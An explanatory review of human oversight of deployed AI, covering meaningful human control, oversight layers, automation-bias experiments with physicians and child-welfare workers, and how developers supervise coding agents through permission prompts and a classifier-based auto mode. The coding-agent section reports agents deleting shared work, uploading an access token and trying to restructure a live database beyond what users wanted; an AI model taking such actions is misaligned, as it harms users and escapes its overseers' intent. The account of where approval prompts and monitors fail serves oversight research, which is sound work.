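# Human control over deployed AI systems: monitoring use, explaining decisions and collecting feedback

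## What human control of an AI system in use requires

Human control of a deployed AI system means that people can see what the system does, understand why, and change or stop it when it goes wrong. This becomes pressing once the system works on real cases, as when hospitals use AI to read scans, banks use it to score borrowers, and employers use it to sort job applicants. Developers test such systems before release, but tests cannot cover every case, and accuracy can decline as the people and equipment around a system change. Most AI governance frameworks therefore call for human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act makes it a legal duty for the uses it classes as high-risk. There is much less agreement on what the person overseeing a system must know and be able to do.

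A hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) shows who is involved when an AI system is in use. An employer asks applicants to record answers to interview questions on video. Software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. The company that develops the software and puts it on the market is the provider. The employer is the deployer, the hiring manager is the user, and the applicant is the affected person, because the score influences her chances whether or not she knows about it. An affected person may never touch the system, like a patient whose scan goes through diagnostic software. An overseer is anyone assigned to monitor the software and intervene. Here the hiring manager is also the overseer for individual applicants, while a technician monitors the scores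 as a whole.

The software in this example is known to transcribe poor audio less accurately, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and a bad transcript can lower an applicant's score. Someone has to notice when this happens and be able to do something about it.

### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should keep such control, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one that would also fit civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person's presence is not enough for control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is "in the loop"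 but has neither the information nor the options to influence what the system does.

The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street and cannot go out to help recognises the reason to help, but their mental process does not respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

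**Tracking** requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the people and the effects. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. A system can get every case at hand right and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake because it had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The interview software has a similar fault, because its score changes with the quality of the sound, which is no reason to turn anyone down.

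The condition requires only that the reasons a system tracks be human, without specifying whose. For a self-driving car, they may be the legislator's traffic rules rather than the driver's own view of those rules. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war has meaningful control of the weapon, and is culpable because of that control. The definition doesn't settle which reasons count in a given setting, so two people who accept it can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, report the complaint that the concept is ill-defined and gives designers little to work with. They try to address this with more concrete properties, including that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority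 to control the system.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving.

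One person must have both kinds of understanding; it isn't enough for different people to have one each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone is competent at something and nobody means harm, but there is still a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. The same could happen in hiring if engineers at the provider know about the accent problem but the hiring manager responsible for the decisions has never heard of it.

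Neither condition requires a human to operate the system directly. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control can also work at a distance, through design, training, institutions, or even road layout. For example, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may stay under meaningful control in a lane where it will never meet one.

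### Control, oversight and the three layers

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use timing and purpose to distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. Control is operational. It acts before or during operation to prevent failures, as a fixed dose range on an infusion pump does. Oversight happens afterwards, or through policy and governance, and aims to find failures, repair them, or give managers an incentive to prevent future ones. For example, a bank exercises oversight when it spots a fraudulent payment the next day and reverses it.

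The distinction matters in practice because oversight can prevent harm only if it is combined with a means of control. An alarm that alerts an engineer prevents nothing unless the engineer can halt the machine. Manheim and Homewood also insist that all oversight depends on the ability to detect failures; an audit of the logs is useless if the auditor cannot recognise a mistake in them.

The border between control and oversight is not sharp. Manheim and Homewood observe that a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line can count as part of the controlled system or as an overseer outside it, depending on where management draws the boundary. Their category of "active oversight" includes people who watch in real time and step in, which others would call control. Gaube and colleagues use "human oversight" for all of this work, including live intervention. This wider sense is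 closer to the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use.

Gaube and colleagues give a working definition of human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer or less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the job and train people for it.

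Gaube and colleagues divide the work into at least three layers. A hospital that uses AI on head scans shows how they differ. The software looks for bleeding in the skull, moves suspicious scans up the queue, marks regions that look abnormal and gives a probability. A radiologist reads the scan and signs the report.

| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports the scan | The software's flags and confidence scores, set against the image and the patient's history, case by case | Override the output (reject, reverse or replace it), get a second opinion, alert the stroke team or neurosurgeons |
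| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly and after updates | Have the model retrained, limit it to certain patients, change local protocols, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, impose sanctions, restrict or withdraw approval |

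The layers exist because each can miss problems that another would catch. A radiologist who overrides a false alarm sees one odd case. Someone has to compare many cases to discover that the software does worse on scans from a particular machine or on a particular group of patients. But averages can also hide a rare and dangerous error that a radiologist would spot at once. People in different layers therefore have to share information, partly through escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise. Responsibility can be lost as work passes between people. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles in their hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

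Real-time oversight also assumes there is an output for someone to review. That assumption is harder to meet with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests. She loses the benefit of the agent if she approves every action, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may learn of a breach of confidence too late to prevent the damage.

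Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the oversight in advance. The group leader sets the agent's rules, values and limits, and specifies when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises her instructions. Baum and colleagues connect this with tracking. A self-driving car can respond well to every immediate reason to brake or yield and still fail the driver's broader plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Instructions given in advance are meant to convey such broader reasons. The argument is philosophical, not a tested method, and it relies heavily on the instructions. They may be incomplete, the system may translate them badly or fail to comply, and the later inspection may miss what went wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore present the proposal as an addition to live intervention.

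### What an overseer needs

Assigning someone to a layer does not make them an effective overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button; for software that ranks university applicants, the right to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider may do. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores as a matter of routine.
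- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which interventions are available with what results. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this. So does a job of watching self-driving cars that is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
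- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist in charge of an admissions system could have the other three and use them to do harm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This overseer is similar to the person required by the tracing condition. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each quality is enough, saying that it depends on the setting. This is reasonable, but it makes the four conditions more useful for identifying ineffective oversight than for confirming that oversight is effective.

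Some threats to oversight come from the work itself. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, becomes more likely as a system gets more reliable. It is then rational for overseers to focus on other things, and after a long run without trouble this inattention becomes a habit. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research showing that overseers miss errors. Conflicting demands can also weaken an overseer's intention to catch errors. For example, a hiring manager may have to find the best candidates quickly while also guarding against unfair scores, and an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into work design, adds that no interface can stop a person with bad intentions, though a motivating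 and satisfying job may make good intentions more likely.

Monitoring, explanation and feedback all serve epistemic access, and each provides a different kind of knowledge. Monitoring shows what the system does. Gaube and colleagues write that for monitoring to succeed, the relevant signs must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. In the hiring example, a warning about a high rate of transcription errors is such a sign, but it does not help a manager who mistakes it for a glitch.

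An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. It can show that a classifier relies on snow, which a count of right and wrong answers may never reveal. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues sketch another hiring system, which infers traits such as creativity from applicants' faces, words and tone of voice, and gives neither the employer nor the candidate any explanation of the score. The employer therefore cannot tell whether a low score reflects a poor candidate or only a flat voice. However, Gaube and colleagues cite a series of studies in which explanations did not reliably produce understanding or better interventions.

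Feedback provides information that people inside the process cannot see. A rejected applicant can report that her microphone failed, and a patient sent home after a clear scan can report that he was back in hospital two days later.

Monitoring, explanations and feedback can all work perfectly and still change nothing if nobody can override the score, suspend the software or get the provider to repair it. Doing so takes permission, skill and time as well as knowledge. Lacking this power may also make people feel less knowledgeable. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash, than people who had a choice. These self-reports do not measure how well participants would have done the job, but they are consistent with Gaube and colleagues' concern that badly designed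 oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, and leaves them as scapegoats when it occurs.

### How many errors an overseer stops

Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest simply multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose, for example, that a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 100 of them are wrong. An overseer who sees a random 5% of the outputs will see 5 of the errors on average. If she notices 60% of those, or 3, and acts on 90% of the ones she notices, she stops 2.7 errors a day and the other 97.3 get through.

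| Change | Errors stopped per day |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| She acts on every error she notices | 3.0 |
| She notices every error she sees | 4.5 |
| She does both | 5.0 |
| She sees 10% of outputs, with no other change | 5.4 |
| She still sees 5%, but software picks outputs that contain 40 of the errors | 21.6 |

Doubling the share of outputs she sees does more than making her flawless on the share she sees now. The three rates multiply, so the lowest has the most room to grow. Coverage could rise twentyfold, noticing by two-thirds and acting by a ninth. But seeing more outputs takes time. If she works alone for eight hours, she has just under a minute for each of 500 outputs, or under half a minute for each of 1,000. If rushing halves her rate of noticing from 60% to 30%, she is back at 2.7.

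Selecting more carefully which outputs people review avoids that drawback, and Sterz and colleagues list such preselection among the aids to oversight. In hiring, for example, a tool could set aside the applicants whom the software has clearly assessed fairly, so that the manager reviews only the rest. This helps only if the tool selects well, because nobody reviews the errors it misses.

The measure also leaves out the harm an overseer can do. Of the 500 outputs she sees each day, 495 are right. If she wrongly rejects 2% of those, she introduces about 10 errors while stopping fewer than 3 of the system's 5. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A needless second look at a scan does far less harm than a missed haemorrhage, but an applicant who is wrongly refused is harmed whether a person or the system made the decision.

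Larger gains come from outside the real-time layer. Suppose that the three errors she notices each day often share a cause, and that this cause produces 30 of the 100 daily errors. If she can report it to someone who can have it fixed, that would prevent 30 errors a day, eleven times as many as she stops by hand. She never sees 95 of the daily errors, and only the people affected can recognise some of them. If one in ten of those people complained and the deployer put each case right, that would correct 9.5 more errors a day, though only after the wrong output had reached them.

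## Physicians checking a heart-sound classifier that gets worse

The calculation above assumed an overseer who notices 60% of the errors she sees. It takes an experiment to find out how many errors a trained professional notices, especially when a reliable system starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports such an experiment with 48 physicians. The physicians worked with an AI system that classified heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero.

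### The experiment

Participants listened through headphones to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. Murmurs and other signs of disturbed blood flow counted as abnormal, but rhythm disorders did not. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, where on the chest the recording was made, and two graphs of the sound. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked. The AI's advice was a single word, "normal" or "abnormal".

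The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had edited its suggestions by hand. The study therefore measures how people respond to an AI's errors, not how accurate a real classifier is. The researchers used a pilot study to help make the four blocks of ten recordings about equally difficult. In the last block, the sound and the graphs came from different recordings, which was an extra sign that something was wrong.

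| Block | AI's accuracy | False alarms | Missed abnormalities | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58% |

Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, which gave a measure of their unaided accuracy. This did not change significantly over the four blocks. In blocks 2 to 4, the physicians' accuracy with the AI was better than the AI's own but worse than their unaided accuracy, so they would have done better without the AI. In block 1, by contrast, they would have done better by accepting every suggestion. To score 81% in that block, they must have rejected at least about one in ten of the AI's correct answers.

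In block 4 the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right only when they rejected its suggestion. Their 58% accuracy therefore means that they overrode 58% of the suggestions and accepted 42%.

Few of them realised that the system had changed. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline without prompting, and 18 reported one when the researchers asked about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which is neutral, even after a block of ten wrong answers. Physicians who answered first also became less confident in their own initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence had fallen by block 3, while trust in the AI fell only in block 4. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgement rather than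 the AI. The published procedure has no step at which participants learned the correct diagnosis, so a physician who disagreed with the AI could not find out which of them was wrong.

The study tested one skill in a quiet room, without a patient to examine or a medical record to read. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors, though controlling for experience did not change the conclusions. The classifier also failed abruptly, whereas real faults may be subtler or come and go, and physicians have to look for them while tired and short of time. All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the trend. Block 4 combined wrong suggestions with mismatched graphs, so their effects cannot be separated.

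### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Having half of the physicians answer first was a test of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think a case through. Medicine used such steps before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. They seem a natural remedy for automation bias, because an early suggestion can anchor later judgement. Someone who has already committed to an answer should find it easier to treat the AI's as one more piece of evidence.

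*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gave the idea early support. In the study, 199 people recruited online saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

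Cognitive forcing, which is meant to protect people from adopting an AI's errors, did not help the physicians. In block 4, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended with 52% accuracy, against 65% for those who saw it first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so every physician who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. This is only weak evidence that forcing does harm, because with 24 people in each group the gap is less than two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out chance.

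Other recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on written diagnostic cases, with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss each case. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources only. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the orders, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, by about nine points.

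Everett and colleagues also found a problem with asking the AI second. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI was meant to list diagnoses independently, but its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The AI had apparently anchored on what the clinician wrote. The trial provides little evidence about a failing system, since the AI alone scored higher than either group.

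There are other reasons to let the physician go first. In vignette experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, patients' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician formed an independent view before consulting the AI. Forming a view first may also help physicians keep their skills.

### How typical the result is

Other experiments confirm that professionals follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

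The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones.

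People can also err by ignoring good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that correctly identified every confirmed case of a severely narrowed heart valve. Cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of the cases. Their reports changed little with the AI's help, and the most experienced were the least likely to change theirs.

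*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do when classifying a heart sound.

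Results also depended on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), but when the human was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). In one study, an AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI alone. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

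The heart-sound study fits only half of this pattern. In block 1 the AI was better than the physicians, and the combination did worse than the AI alone, as expected from the meta-analysis. In the later blocks the physicians were better, but the combination did worse than they did alone. One plausible reason is that they did not know they were better. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and block 1 had given them little reason to doubt it. Skill at a task may help people judge a system whose quality is stable, but help much less when the quality changes without notice.

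More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though the second figure comes from just 54 experiments. Results were better when people and AI divided the work. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but it is relevant to oversight, where the human typically repeats a judgement the AI has already made.

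### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For some time a glitch fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

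The workers had not followed the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of those underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The tool also labelled the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the label. They investigated 66% of these cases overall, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake.

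This success had limits. Many of the errors were small, and a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction. When scores were too high, the workers clearly tended to correct them only at the top of the scale. They also seem to have compensated for bad scores without recognising the fault behind them, since De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs. Similarly, the physicians checking heart sounds overrode many wrong suggestions, but few noticed that the system was failing.

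A later field experiment shows that such workers can add to a score even when it is working. In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether teams of social workers in another American county could see a similar score. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could see it. The teams did not simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score, by summing up a family's history, freed them to discuss matters it left out, such as who had custody and what had changed recently. In a simulation, automatically investigating the highest-scoring children did no better than the teams, even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm.

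### What helps people to catch errors

The clearest difference between the hotline and the heart-sound study is that the hotline workers had independent information. They heard the caller's account, which the tool never used, and could look up the correct records themselves. The physicians had only the recording and its graphs. People who can check a suggestion only against their own reading of the same data can disagree with it, but they cannot easily determine who is right. In a clinic, an examination or the patient's history might settle the disagreement.

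Time is also necessary, but the physicians already had it, since they could replay each recording as often as they liked. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline workers benefited from having time to inspect the records. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the gains came almost entirely from complex cases, including those that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. Extra time probably helps most when there is more information to look up.

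The hotline workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who have the score from the start would do as well. The mammogram results suggest that experience offers some protection, but even very experienced readers misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images.

Physicians who never learn whether they were right may need more than feedback on past errors, as Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because recovery rates in both groups were 70% with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once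 whether the patient had recovered. They still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it as more effective in the "highly sensitive" group.

The physicians were misled partly because their own choices shaped the evidence. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only 14 of the other 30, so the false label would seem right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians rated it as fairly effective and still believed the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing else is known about the patient.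 Even so, the result suggests that feedback should come as a comparison that tests the AI, such as its error rate by type of case, instead of one patient's outcome at a time.

### Whether to keep the human check

Physicians' review of the heart-sound classifier raised accuracy from 0% to 58% in block 4 but lowered it from 90% to 81% in block 1. If a system were always in one of these two states, the review would improve overall accuracy only if the system failed completely more than about 13% of the time. No hospital would knowingly keep a system that failed that often, which is a serious objection to relying on physicians' review as the main protection.

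However, this calculation is too simple to justify removing the physicians. It treats a missed murmur and a needless referral as equally bad, and it assumes that someone else would notice the classifier failing, when an unchecked system could keep failing for months. The physicians in the study also had less information than they would have in a clinic, and the hotline workers show what people can do with more. The evidence favours keeping a human check where the person has information the system lacks, and measuring what the check achieves.

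Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study, proposes inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would replace the assumed 60% in the earlier calculation with a measured figure. The planted errors would need to appear at unpredictable times, and someone would have to remove any the reviewers missed before they reached a patient.

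Schlicker and colleagues would also leave more of the detection of malfunctions to the systemic layer, meaning hospitals and developers. Physicians' initial answers could help with this, even though answering first did not make the physicians in the study more accurate. If physicians alone are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 26% of recordings and with a 60% accurate one on 44%. A physician who hears ten recordings would see disagreements rise from two or three to four or five, which could easily be chance. A hospital that pooled 240 recordings would see them rise from about 62 to 106, which is unlikely to be chance.

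## Software developers approving the actions of a coding agent

Each physician in the heart-sound study judged 40 recordings, whereas a software developer who works with a coding agent may make dozens or hundreds of similar decisions every day. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks in many steps. To fix a login error, for example, it searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used coding agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Much of the evidence on how people supervise these agents concerns Claude Code, because its developer, Anthropic, has published figures on its use.

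### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent can delete files or expose a password while it works, even if the code it delivers is good and shows no sign of the harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted lines of work stored on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. In each case, the agent was working on the user's task but took more initiative than the user wanted.

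Permission prompts are meant to stop such actions. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the proposed action for the user to allow or refuse. The user can also turn off prompts for commands of that kind.

An approval prompt lets the user stop an action before it happens, but often gives them too little information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, points out that prompts show a command and not its effect on the files. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

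Users can also ask the agent for a plan first. The agent then studies the project and describes the changes it would make, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company had earlier reported a figure of 93%. Anthropic concludes that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

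Developers may be approving a coding agent's actions without reading them, but a high approval rate alone does not prove it, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. Suppose that 1% of approval prompts deserve refusal. A developer who read every prompt and never made a mistake would approve 99% of them. A developer who read nothing and refused 3% at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would stop only 3% of the dangerous commands. The important measure is how often developers refuse dangerous commands, which can't be determined from the overall approval rate.

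The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still see. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, so they do not approve everything put in front of them. Part of the gap probably comes from the format. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the usual one-line command gives them the least. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the option on the screen is to keep planning and tell Claude what to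 change. Many rejections may therefore be requests for a revision.

Plans also give people more to disagree with. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers who reject some plans may therefore be checking closely whether the agent is doing the right work, but still overlook a dangerous step in a plan they like.

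Surveys give more direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, about 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

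Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not always review its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Although people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

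### Why automatic approval and interruptions rise together

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on a privacy-preserving analysis of usage, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

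The two trends are compatible because a user can correct an agent either by refusing an action or by interrupting. If an agent goes wrong at the fourth of ten steps, a user who approves each step can refuse the fourth without interrupting, while a user who has turned approvals off has to notice the mistake and interrupt the agent. Anthropic therefore interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and intervening.

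Other explanations may account for part of the trend. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. And the people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection, either. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting can help when a task goes wrong over several minutes, but it is little use against a command that deletes a folder in a second. The survey by Wu and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt that watching the agent makes up for no longer approving each action. Although 57% of the developers said they watched the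 agent and intervened when necessary, those who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to a second model. It released a preview of this "auto mode" in March 2026. At that time, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) still described asking before every file change and shell command as the safe default. From 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal and code-editor sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Users can switch back, administrators can turn it off, and sessions in organisations that use the configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

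In auto mode, routine actions such as reading files run immediately. A language model acting as a classifier reviews riskier actions before they run. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, unless the user has authorised them. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only their local copies. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again.

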